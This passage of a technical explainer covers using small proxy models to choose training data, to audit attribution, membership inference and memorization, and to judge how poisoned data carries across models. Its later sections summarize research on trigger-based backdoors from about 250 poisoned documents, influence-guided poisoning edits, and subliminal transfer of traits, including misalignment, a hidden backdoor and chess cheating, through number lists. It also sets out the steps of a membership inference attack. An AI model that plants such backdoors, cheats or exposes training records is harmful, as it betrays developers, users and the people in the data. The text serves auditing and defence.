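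How large the proxy model must be depends on the benchmark. Tiny models could predict the order on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but predicting it on HellaSwag took much more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained copies of the 1B model itself gave better than trivial predictions.

Small models were often more informative when Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. On two programming benchmarks, this change raised the share of correct data choices from about chance to 80%. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

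*DataDecide* also tested extrapolating from several small model sizes, using eight versions of a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from compute. None chose datasets better than a single small size did for the same compute. In principle, extrapolation can predict when one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which a single size cannot. New extrapolation methods can be tested on *DataDecide*. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses *DataDecide*'s 25 datasets and small proxy models of 4 million to 90 million parameters to test whether other measures can rank datasets without running any benchmarks on the proxies.

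### Training settings can reverse the order

All *DataDecide* models of the same size were trained with the same settings, whichever dataset they used. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that datasets should instead be compared by the best model each gives after the settings are tuned for it. Their reason is that in a company, one team often chooses the data and another then adjusts the settings to suit it.

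The learning rate matters most. Wang and colleagues trained a 125M model on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM gave better results at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, but the stricter version did better at the slightly higher one. They repeated the runs with three seeds, so a single lucky run doesn't explain the reversal.

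An approximation for a single training step shows how this can happen:

change in validation loss ≈ −η · *a* + (η²/2) · *b*

Here η is the learning rate, *a* measures how closely the gradient on the training data matches the gradient on the held-out validation text, and *b* measures how sharply the validation loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset X has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 4, while dataset Y has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1. At η = 0.1, X reduces the loss by 0.080 and Y by 0.075. At η = 0.2, X reduces it by 0.12 and Y by 0.14, so Y is better at the higher learning rate.

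The second term becomes negligible when η is very small. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. A proxy trained this way may be a poor model, but the team only needs its ranking of the datasets.

They tested the idea on 23 datasets, tuning the larger target model's settings separately for each. The rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low rates for all three proxy designs. If the underlying results are normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to choosing the better of two datasets about 78% and 88% of the time, respectively.

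Choosing a dataset with a standard-rate proxy could raise the target's validation loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best dataset. An increase of 0.25 means the model typically gives each correct token about 22% less probability.

A proxy trained at a very low learning rate mainly measures how closely the training data resembles the validation text, so a narrow validation set could lead to a narrow choice of training data. In these experiments, the validation text came from The Pile, a large text collection, as did the mixtures that made up 10 of the 23 datasets. Rankings by benchmark accuracy also improved, which is reassuring. The experiments covered only models of up to 1 billion parameters that saw each passage once, and the method may work less well when training repeats the data.

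### Checking before the full run

Testing the datasets on a mid-sized model can reveal whether their ranking reverses before the team commits to training the target model. Testing the proxy's top three or four datasets, with the learning rate tuned for each, is safer than testing only its first choice. Comparing the results with random selection and with a method that needs little compute shows whether scoring helped and whether the proxy was necessary. For Llama 2 7B, choosing examples by matching words gained at most 1.1 points over random selection, compared with 2.6 to 3.7 for Xia and colleagues' method.

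The check itself is noisy. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a 1B model's accuracy between seeds could be as high as 2 points on a single benchmark. With that much noise, if one dataset is truly better by 1 point, comparing single runs would favour the wrong dataset 36% of the time, and comparing three-run averages would do so 27% of the time. Averaging over many benchmarks should help. If the datasets are still too close to separate, the team can choose on other grounds, such as licensing.

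*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes using Qwen 2.5 1.5B to search for good fine-tuning data, then training the 7B model on both strong and weak selections. The two models' rankings of the selections correlated at 0.82. Strong selections generally remained competitive on the larger model, and weak ones did not reliably become strong. This was a single test within one model family, so it supports using the small model to shortlist selections more than using it to pick the best one.

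The largest target model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters. A company training a much larger model has to extrapolate from these results, which makes the mid-sized check more important. The check should also cover skills that the team didn't select for, because choosing data to improve one benchmark can remove text that the model needs for other tasks.

### Shared filters and shared gaps

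Many developers use scores that others have computed. Public datasets such as C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their creators removed much of the low-quality and repeated text. Some also come with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents. Several *DataDecide* datasets contain only the 3% to 20% of documents that such a classifier rated highest.

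Sharing this work saves a lot of compute and gives small research groups data they could not have prepared themselves. But if a popular classifier underrates some kind of text, such as transcripts of regional speech, every model that uses its selections will train on less of that text.

Suppose five developers each keep 10% of the same web archive. If their classifiers chose pages independently, 41% of the pages would reach at least one model (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five developers used the same classifier, only 10% would. Separate classifiers agree on many pages in practice, so the real figure for them would fall between 10% and 41%. Losing variety is harmless if the missing pages are spam, but not if they contain the only good account of a subject.

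Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 33% and 13%.

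Two models could give the same wrong answers because they share training data, or because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If each question has three wrong answers, and each model independently chooses the most tempting one in 75% of its mistakes, the models would agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, even with no training data in common.

Tempting wrong answers alone are less likely to explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. On the second leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. But Kim and colleagues' main analysis didn't include a measure of how much training data two models shared. Models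 from one developer often share data, training methods and starting parameters, any of which could explain the developer effect. The study also measured mistakes on exam questions, which are weak evidence of whether the models would rank training examples alike.

The *DataDecide* models would allow a more direct test. Models of the same size share an architecture and training settings but differ in data and seed. Researchers could measure how often two models make the same mistakes when they trained on the same dataset, on different datasets filtered by one classifier, or on datasets filtered by different classifiers. If a shared classifier causes shared mistakes, agreement should be higher in the second group than in the third. The datasets would need to overlap by similar amounts in those two groups, because shared pages could also raise agreement.

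Until someone runs such a test, a team should be careful about using one language model to grade another during the mid-sized check. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overestimates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own developer. A set of human-checked answers would reveal mistakes that the judge and the new model share.

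## Auditing a model through a proxy

A team choosing training data can check its choice by training the target model. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a hospital that supplied patient records, often can't. The developer may keep the target's parameters secret, and retraining it may take far more compute than the auditor has. The auditor then has to study a proxy and draw conclusions about the target from it. How well this works depends on what the auditor wants to know:

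- which training examples caused something the target does
- which records an attacker could show to have been in the training data
- which passages a model will memorize if a developer trains it on a given dataset

### Tracing a behaviour without the model

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well outsiders can estimate influence without the target model's parameters. In some scenarios, the outsider knows the general architecture but not details such as the number of layers. In others, the outsider can only query the target or has no access to it at all.

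In every scenario, the outsider has the complete training data. This is a demanding assumption for commercial models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish summaries of their training data, but a summary is not enough to train a proxy.

Zhang and colleagues trained each proxy on the same data as the target and computed influence scores with TRAK. They used the scores to predict the target's outputs after retraining it on 50 random subsets of the data. The targets were a small residual network (ResNet-9) that tells cats from dogs, a transformer that generates piano music, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The last column compares each proxy's datamodeling score with that of a proxy with the same design as the target.

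| Target | Proxy | Parameters relative to target | Datamodeling score | Share of the identical design's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 | 100% |
| ResNet-9 | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 86% |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 | 65% |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 | 42% |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 31% |
| ResNet-9 | Fully connected network | 0.04 | 0.05 | 16% |
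| Music transformer, 6 layers | Same, 6 layers | 1 | 0.46 | 100% |
| Music transformer, 6 layers | Same, 3 layers | 0.5 | 0.45 | 98% |
| Music transformer, 6 layers | Same, 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.29 | 63% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.17 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 3-million-parameter GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 62% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size. The deeper ResNet-9 has about as many parameters as ResNet-18 but was nearly three times as accurate. However, knowing the general type of architecture isn't enough. ResNet-18 is also a residual network, yet it did worse than a plain convolutional network with about a fortieth of its parameters. An auditor who knew only that the target was "a ResNet" could not tell whether to expect a score near 0.28 or near 0.10. Zhang and colleagues trained all the image networks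 for 20 epochs, which may have suited some better than others.

The text results are encouraging, but every text proxy was a version of GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Llama model could stand in for a Qwen model. In the study of bad advice, influence rankings from different model families only partly agreed.

An auditor who can query the target might try to improve the proxy by distillation, training it to match the target's output probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the proxies' outputs moved closer to the target's, but their datamodeling scores barely changed. The largest gain was from 0.28 to 0.31, and ResNet-18 rose only from 0.10 to 0.11. Two networks can give nearly the same answers while their gradients on the training examples differ, so an auditor shouldn't trust a proxy's influence scores just because its answers match the target's.

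The scores also provide less information about the target than they may seem to. GPT-2 scored 0.18 when Zhang and colleagues computed the influence scores before fine-tuning it on the Wikipedia articles, and 0.16 when they computed them afterwards. The scores from before fine-tuning can't reflect anything the target learned from those articles. They probably reflect which articles resemble each other, which hardly depends on the target. This helps save compute, but it means a plausible list of influential examples is weak evidence that the proxy works like the target.

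Zhang and colleagues point out another limit. The datamodeling score measures how well a proxy predicts a design's behaviour across many training runs, but an auditor usually wants to explain one particular model, whose behaviour also depends on its random seed.

### Detecting whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can reveal private facts. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who shows that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person has the disease.

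The simplest attack classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is low. But an easy record has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) found that this attack identified almost none of CIFAR-10's training images when it was allowed to wrongly flag only 0.1% of other images.

Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), uses reference models to work out what output to expect for each record:

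1. Train many reference models on random halves of a pool of data, so that about half of them train on any given record.
2. For each reference model, convert the probability *p* of the record's correct label to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Fit one normal curve to the results from models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
3. Query the target and calculate how much more likely its output is under the first curve than under the second.

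Suppose the target model predicts diagnoses. For one patient's record, reference models trained on it give the correct diagnosis average log-odds of 3 (a probability of 95%), and the others give it average log-odds of 0 (50%). The standard deviation is 1 in both groups. If the target gives the correct diagnosis log-odds of 2.5 (92%), that output is about 20 times as likely if the target trained on the record as if it hadn't. The attacker flags the record if this ratio exceeds a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare. With 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 8.4% of CIFAR-10's training images and 27.6% of CIFAR-100's.

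The reference models don't need exactly the same architecture as the target. Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 that someone else had trained on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected about 5% of the training images with ResNet-34 reference models and about 4% with ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. In other tests, guessing the wrong optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) made little difference. Wrong guesses about how the developer had flipped, shifted or masked the training images mattered most.

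This doesn't show that the same records are exposed in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, because the attacker queried the target in every test and used the reference models only to interpret its output. An auditor therefore needs query access to the target to run this attack, but can use reference models of a somewhat different design.

A poor match can also raise the false-positive rate above the level the auditor intended. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, cite earlier evidence that thresholds set on reference models transfer poorly between architectures. They also stress that false positives matter more when few of the candidate records were in the training data:

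precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the share of candidate records that were in the training data, TPR is the share of those records that the attack detects, and FPR is the share of the remaining records that it wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to the CIFAR-10 detection rate of 8.4%.

| Share of candidates in the training data | Precision if FPR is 0.1% | Precision if FPR is really 0.3% |
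|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 76% |
| 1% | 46% | 22% |

### Whether models expose the same records

An auditor who can't query the target can only find the exposed records in a proxy and assume that the target exposes them too. No published study appears to have tested this assumption by comparing individual records across architectures. It is reasonable to expect some agreement, but exposure varies so much between runs of one model that agreement on individual records is unlikely to be high.

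Unusual records are easier to detect. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images at a time to CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart the two normal curves were for each image. Correctly labelled images from ImageNet were somewhat easier to detect than ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-10 images with random labels were much easier. These differences come from the data, so the invented tabby labelled "dog" would probably be easy to detect in any network that learned its label.

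The distance between the curves also resembles Feldman and Zhang's memorization score, which was closely matched across convolutional networks of similar accuracy. But that score is an average over many networks, while an auditor is examining a single model.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference the seed makes. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter language model on the same set of about 500,000 web passages, changing only the seed, and attacked every copy with the same 128 reference models.

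The attack's overall success hardly varied across the 127 copies. For every copy, the chance that it scored a random training passage above a random non-training passage was about 75%. Its decisions about individual passages were much less stable. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions for 18.4% of the training passages were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. With a looser definition of instability, the share was 39.8%.

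Correct detections could be unstable too. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of them were for passages that the attack flagged in only about half of the copies. An auditor who attacked one copy and applied the decisions to another would therefore make many mistakes, even though the copies shared the same architecture and data.

Jebreel and colleagues repeated LiRA with different seeds and training variations, mainly on image classifiers. At very low false-positive rates, the set of records flagged as "vulnerable" changed substantially from run to run. Rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable, although the top few records in a single run still weren't reliable. Averaging the ratios over several proxies and sorting records into broad bands of exposure is therefore safer than reporting a short list from one proxy.

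A small model may also misrepresent how exposed a larger model's data is overall. Hayes and colleagues trained models of several sizes for one epoch each, giving larger models proportionally more text. The table shows the chance that the attack scored a random training passage above a random passage that was not in the training data.

| Parameters | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
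| 10 million | 59% |
| 85 million | 70% |
| 302 million | 69% |
| 489 million | 55% |
| 604 million | 65% |
| 1,018 million | 55% |

Differences between training runs may explain some of the irregularity. When Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million passages, larger models were consistently more exposed. An auditor comparing models of two sizes therefore needs to know how much text each one was trained on.

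Extraction tests can't replace membership inference either. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a passage by membership inference and how easily they could extract it. Membership inference may therefore detect a training passage that can't be extracted from the proxy.

A weak attack can also make a model look safer than it is. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, found that two weaker attacks missed some training records that a stronger attack showed were highly vulnerable. The weaker attacks probably missed records whose loss stays high even after training. Suppose training lowers the loss on the mislabelled tabby from 3.5 to 1.0. The drop is large, but 1.0 is still higher than the loss on most photographs the network never trained on, so an attack that looks only for low losses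 would miss the tabby.

### Predicting what a new model will memorize

A developer may want to remove risky passages before distilling a small model from a large one. Borkar and colleagues built a classifier for this purpose, using two features that don't require the small model: the large model's perplexity on a passage and the passage's compressed size.

They tested the classifier on the 1.4B Pythia model (the student) they had distilled from their fine-tuned 12B model (the teacher). The student had memorized 706 of the million training passages. The classifier's AUC was 0.9998, meaning that it almost always scored a memorized passage above a non-memorized one. It found every memorized passage in the test data, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorized. Adding features from an ordinary fine-tuned 1.4B model made no meaningful difference.

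The test was easier than the real task. It had three non-memorized passages for every memorized one, whereas the full dataset had about 1,400. The classifier's precision on the test data was 99.4%, which means it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the non-memorized passages. At the same rate on the full dataset, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 passages and correctly flag 706, so its precision would be about 26%.

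The non-memorized passages were also a random sample, so most were ordinary web text, which compresses much less than the passages the student memorized. A harder test would use non-memorized passages that resemble the memorized ones. Borkar and colleagues came close to this by comparing the passages the student had memorized with those that only the ordinary 1.4B model had memorized. The teacher's perplexity alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.745. This result leaves out compressed size, so it doesn't test the full classifier, but it suggests that much of the near-perfect score came from easy comparisons.

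The classifier also had to learn from passages that the student was known to have memorized. A developer who hasn't trained the student yet doesn't know which passages those are, and would need to fit the classifier on an earlier model and hope that it also worked on the new one. Changing the dataset altered the result even within the Pythia family. When Borkar and colleagues fitted a classifier to Pythia models trained on Wikipedia text, precision was 95% and recall was 97%, and the most important feature was the teacher's perplexity instead of compressed size. If one passage in a thousand were memorized, those error rates would give a precision of only about 6%.

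Low precision does little harm if the developer only wants to filter the data. Removing all the flagged web passages would discard about 2,700 of a million, including nearly all the ones the student would memorize. But the developer would be wrong to tell the owner of a flagged passage that the model will probably reproduce it.

To test whether removal works, Borkar and colleagues deleted the 706 memorized passages and distilled a new student from the same teacher. Earlier research had found that models may memorize new examples once the most easily memorized ones are gone, but the new student memorized only four other passages. However, the experiment removed passages the first student had already memorized, not ones the classifier had flagged in advance. A full test would apply an existing classifier to new data, remove what it flags, and then train the student.

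The distillation method can change which passages a student memorizes. The 706 passages came from a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Borkar and colleagues trained another student on text generated by the teacher, as a developer might if they could access only a commercial model's output. This student memorized passages at about the same rate, but around 30% of them were different from the first student's. It also memorized 50 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary 1.4B model had not, compared with 18 for the first student.

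None of this shows that a classifier fitted to one family would work for another. Borkar and colleagues tested each family's classifier only on that family and reported no overlap between the families' memorized examples. A classifier might still transfer better than a list of passages, because every family's classifier relied mainly on compressed size for the web text. But Pythia had high perplexity on the passages that OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 memorized, so a classifier that relied heavily on Pythia's perplexity could miss them. Applying Pythia's classifier to the passages OLMo 2 memorized could test this.

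### Positive and clean results

When a proxy memorizes a passage, the auditor has good reason to test that passage on the target, but the target may also have memorized passages that the proxy did not. The Pythia teacher and student, which trained on the same million passages, show how informative each result is. One model serves as the proxy, and the auditor uses its memorized passages to predict which ones the other has memorized.

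| | Teacher as proxy for student | Student as proxy for teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Passages the proxy memorized | 3,327 | 706 |
| Passages both memorized | 694 | 694 |
| Precision | 694/3,327 = 21% | 694/706 = 98% |
| Recall | 694/706 = 98% | 694/3,327 = 21% |
| Passages the audit missed | 12 | 2,633 |
| Chance that the target memorized a passage, before the audit | 0.07% | 0.33% |
| After a positive result | 21% | 98% |
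| After a clean result | 0.001% | 0.26% |

A positive result is informative whichever model is the proxy. Even at 21% precision, it raises the chance that the target memorized the passage by a factor of about 300. A clean result is much less dependable. If the student is the proxy, a clean result lowers that chance only from 0.33% to 0.26%, and the audit misses 79% of the passages the teacher memorized. If the teacher is the proxy, a clean result is strong evidence that the student did not memorize the passage, but the audit still misses 12 passages, which could include the patient record that prompted the audit.

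Calculating precision and recall requires testing both models, but an auditor who can query the target can estimate them from samples. To estimate precision, the auditor can test a random sample of the proxy's positives on the target. To estimate recall, the auditor can prompt the target with a random sample of passages and check what share of the ones it reproduces were also positive on the proxy. This may take many prompts because memorization is rare. If the target reproduces 50 passages and the proxy had memorized 20 of them, recall is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%.

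The auditor can also use recall to estimate how many memorized passages the proxy missed. If the auditor confirms 60 of the proxy's positives on the target and recall is 40%, the target has probably memorized about 150 of the passages tested (60/0.4), so the proxy missed about 90.

Suppose instead that the proxy finds nothing. At a recall of 40%, it would miss any one memorized passage 60% of the time. If the target had memorized three passages and the misses were independent, the audit would miss all three 22% of the time (0.6³). The real risk could be higher, because misses tend to occur together. Small models are especially likely to miss ordinary prose, so a small proxy could find plenty of memorized code and none of the memorized letters.

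The way to confirm a positive depends on the question. To check for memorized text, the auditor can prompt the target with the start of the passage and see whether it produces the rest. To test whether an example was in the training data, the auditor can run LiRA on the target, using reference models trained on similar data. Confirming that an example caused a behaviour is harder because it requires retraining the target without the example, which usually only the developer can do. The auditor can ask the developer to retrain the target without the highest-scored group of examples and, in a separate run, without a random group of the same size. If the developer refuses, the auditor can still report the examples as possible causes, along with the proxy's architecture and how well its scores predicted the behaviour of other models.

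## Judging whether tampered training data would affect other models

A defender who finds tampered text in a public dataset has to work out which models it could have changed, whereas an auditor starts with a model and looks for the data behind its behaviour. Suppose a team finds a few hundred planted pages in a web dataset, and its small test model picks up an unwanted behaviour from them. The team must decide whether to warn everyone who used the dataset or only developers whose models resemble the test model. That decision depends mostly on how the tampering works.

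### Two kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model behaves in a way its developer doesn't want. Often the aim is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in its input.

In content poisoning, the planted examples contain the unwanted behaviour. If gibberish follows the trigger in every planted document, any model can lower its loss on those documents by learning to write gibberish after the trigger. The same documents should therefore affect models with other designs, much as the same bad advice made models from four families misaligned.

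In model-tuned poisoning, the attacker works out which small changes to ordinary examples would push one model towards the behaviour. The altered examples may look harmless, such as a photograph of a car that still looks like a car and has the label "car".

A rough calculation shows why such changes should carry over less well. For a small edit δ to a photograph,

effect on model A ≈ g_A · δ

where g_A lists how much the behaviour would change for a slight change in each pixel value. The most effective edit of a given size points in the direction of g_A. If someone trains model B on the same edited photograph, the effect is a fraction of the largest that an edit of that size could have on B, and that fraction is the cosine of the angle between g_A and g_B. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of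 about 0.02, positive or negative. Real networks rely on some of the same visual features, so their directions aren't completely unrelated, and we should expect some transfer.

### Content poisoning in larger models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether large models are safer because they train on much more clean text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for every setting. In the training data, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger.

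The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. The effect changed little even though the share fell by a factor of about 20. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and all the successful attacks ended above 200.

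The researchers found a similar pattern with other models and behaviours. They continued training a 6.9B Pythia model on documents that switched from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which the model answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

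These experiments support the idea that content poisoning doesn't depend on one model's internals, but they don't measure how often it transfers between model families, because Souly and colleagues didn't train different families on the same poisoned dataset. The figure of 250 examples isn't a general threshold either, since a more complicated behaviour might require more.

Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia model on clean text, the language switch became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows. So a finished assistant may be less affected than its base model (the model before fine-tuning), but a defender can't assume it is.

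### Edits tuned to one network

Earlier claims about poisoned images were hard to compare because researchers tested each method differently. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) re-tested methods under common conditions. Their success depended heavily on the details of the test, and the paper concluded that existing methods might not work in realistic settings. If changing the test can defeat an attack, its success on one network is weak evidence that it would work on another.

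Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *Infusion*, using influence functions to decide which training examples to edit and how. In each experiment, they chose a test photograph and a label they wanted the network to give it, such as "ship" for a car, then slightly changed 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They tried all ten labels for each of 200 photographs. After one more epoch of training, the probability of the chosen label had risen in all 2,000 experiments. The network gave that label in 37% of them, up from 10%.

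The edits transferred much less well between designs. Rosser and colleagues computed edits with a small residual network and used them to train a plain convolutional network, then did the reverse. Transfer was weak both ways, though generally stronger from the plain network to the residual one. For some pairs of classes, the probability of the chosen label rose by 0.2 to 0.5, compared with at most 0.1 for random noise. But these figures come from a chart of the best result for each pair, so the typical effect was probably smaller. The networks also trained on the edited images for only one epoch, starting from a nearly finished checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show how the edits would affect a network trained from scratch.

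The method has had even less success with language models. In a small transformer trained on letter-shifting ciphers, the edits raised the probability of the chosen wrong answer but barely reduced the model's confidence in the right one. They mostly amplified tendencies the model already had. An attacker could not plant these edits in a public dataset, because they changed the numbers that represent the text inside the model rather than the text itself. Rosser and colleagues also edited actual text for a small story-writing model, but they describe the resulting shifts in word probabilities as preliminary. Luo and colleagues note that the effects on transformers and language models shrink further with longer training.

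For now, influence-guided edits seem to be a minor threat to language models, even to the model the attacker studied. A defender who finds such edits in an image dataset has most reason to worry about networks with the same design as the attacker's, though the edits may affect others too.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning depends much more on the specific model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a teacher model that favoured owls to generate lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student began to favour owls too, although the lists never mentioned owls. They reported that this happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model. The version later published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), includes broad misalignment among the transmitted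 traits.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize the original explanation, which relies on shared starting parameters. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's parameters are those of the base model plus a small shift Δ that produces the trait. Let J be a table of how fast the base model's outputs on the number prompts change with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same base and takes one step, with learning rate η, to reduce half the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's will move by

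step ≈ η · Jᵀ(JΔ)

The dot product of this step with Δ is η · |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's shift and will usually move towards it, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting parameters, because its J is different and the same shift may have no recognizable effect on it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply the effect falls off. The researchers prompted Qwen 2.5 7B to love cats, had it generate number lists, and fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen 2.5 on those lists. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model named cats as its favourite animal.

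| Student | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, the teacher's own base | 2.0% | 67.7% | +65.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% | −3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% | +0.7 |

The 67.7% is an average over six seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 86%. In tests between Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B, run in both directions with three animals, the changes ranged from −5.8 to +1.3 points. Belonging to the same family was therefore not enough. The Qwen models share a name and a developer, but each size was pretrained separately.

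Blank and colleagues explain the result with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations in such a direction. This changes what the teacher writes about animals, which another model could interpret, and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. Only the second effect remains in a list of numbers. In support of this, steering a model along its own trait directions made it better at predicting number lists from a version of itself with the trait, whereas steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. Steering did help OLMo 3 7B Instruct and OLMo 3 7B Think, two variants from the same family, predict each other's lists.

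### Weak transfer to other models

Two later studies found that number lists from one model can affect a different model, though usually much less. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million lists from a cat-loving Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap. Blank and colleagues typically used 10,000 lists, which may have been too few to produce such a small effect.

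Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. They fine-tuned many students under different settings and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students.

| Difference between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
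|---|---|---|
| None (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Architecture (Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model. The typical effect is small without one, but the largest rise between Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order was 61 points. The strongest results between Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the risk in ordinary use.

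Transfer was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token. A preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 pairs the student acquired more of it than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. Learning this way requires running the teacher during training, so a fixed list of numbers in a public dataset doesn't pose the same risk. The result matters more to a developer who distils a model from a suspect one.

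A Nature Asia summary of Cloud and colleagues' research cautions that the traits they chose, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that number lists can transfer more complicated behaviour from a teacher model to a student with the same base model. One student partly acquired a backdoor, answering in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a female name and never when it contained a male name. Another tried to cheat in 58.3% of its chess games, up from 10.9% before training.

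### Transfer through ordinary language

Transfer between families is much stronger when the data consists of ordinary questions and answers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, prompted Gemma 3 12B to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, while it answered general instructions briefly. They removed answers that referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. They then asked each student for its favourite member of a category, such as its favourite religion, in 50 different wordings. These are the success rates for three of the students:

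| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 96% | 12% |

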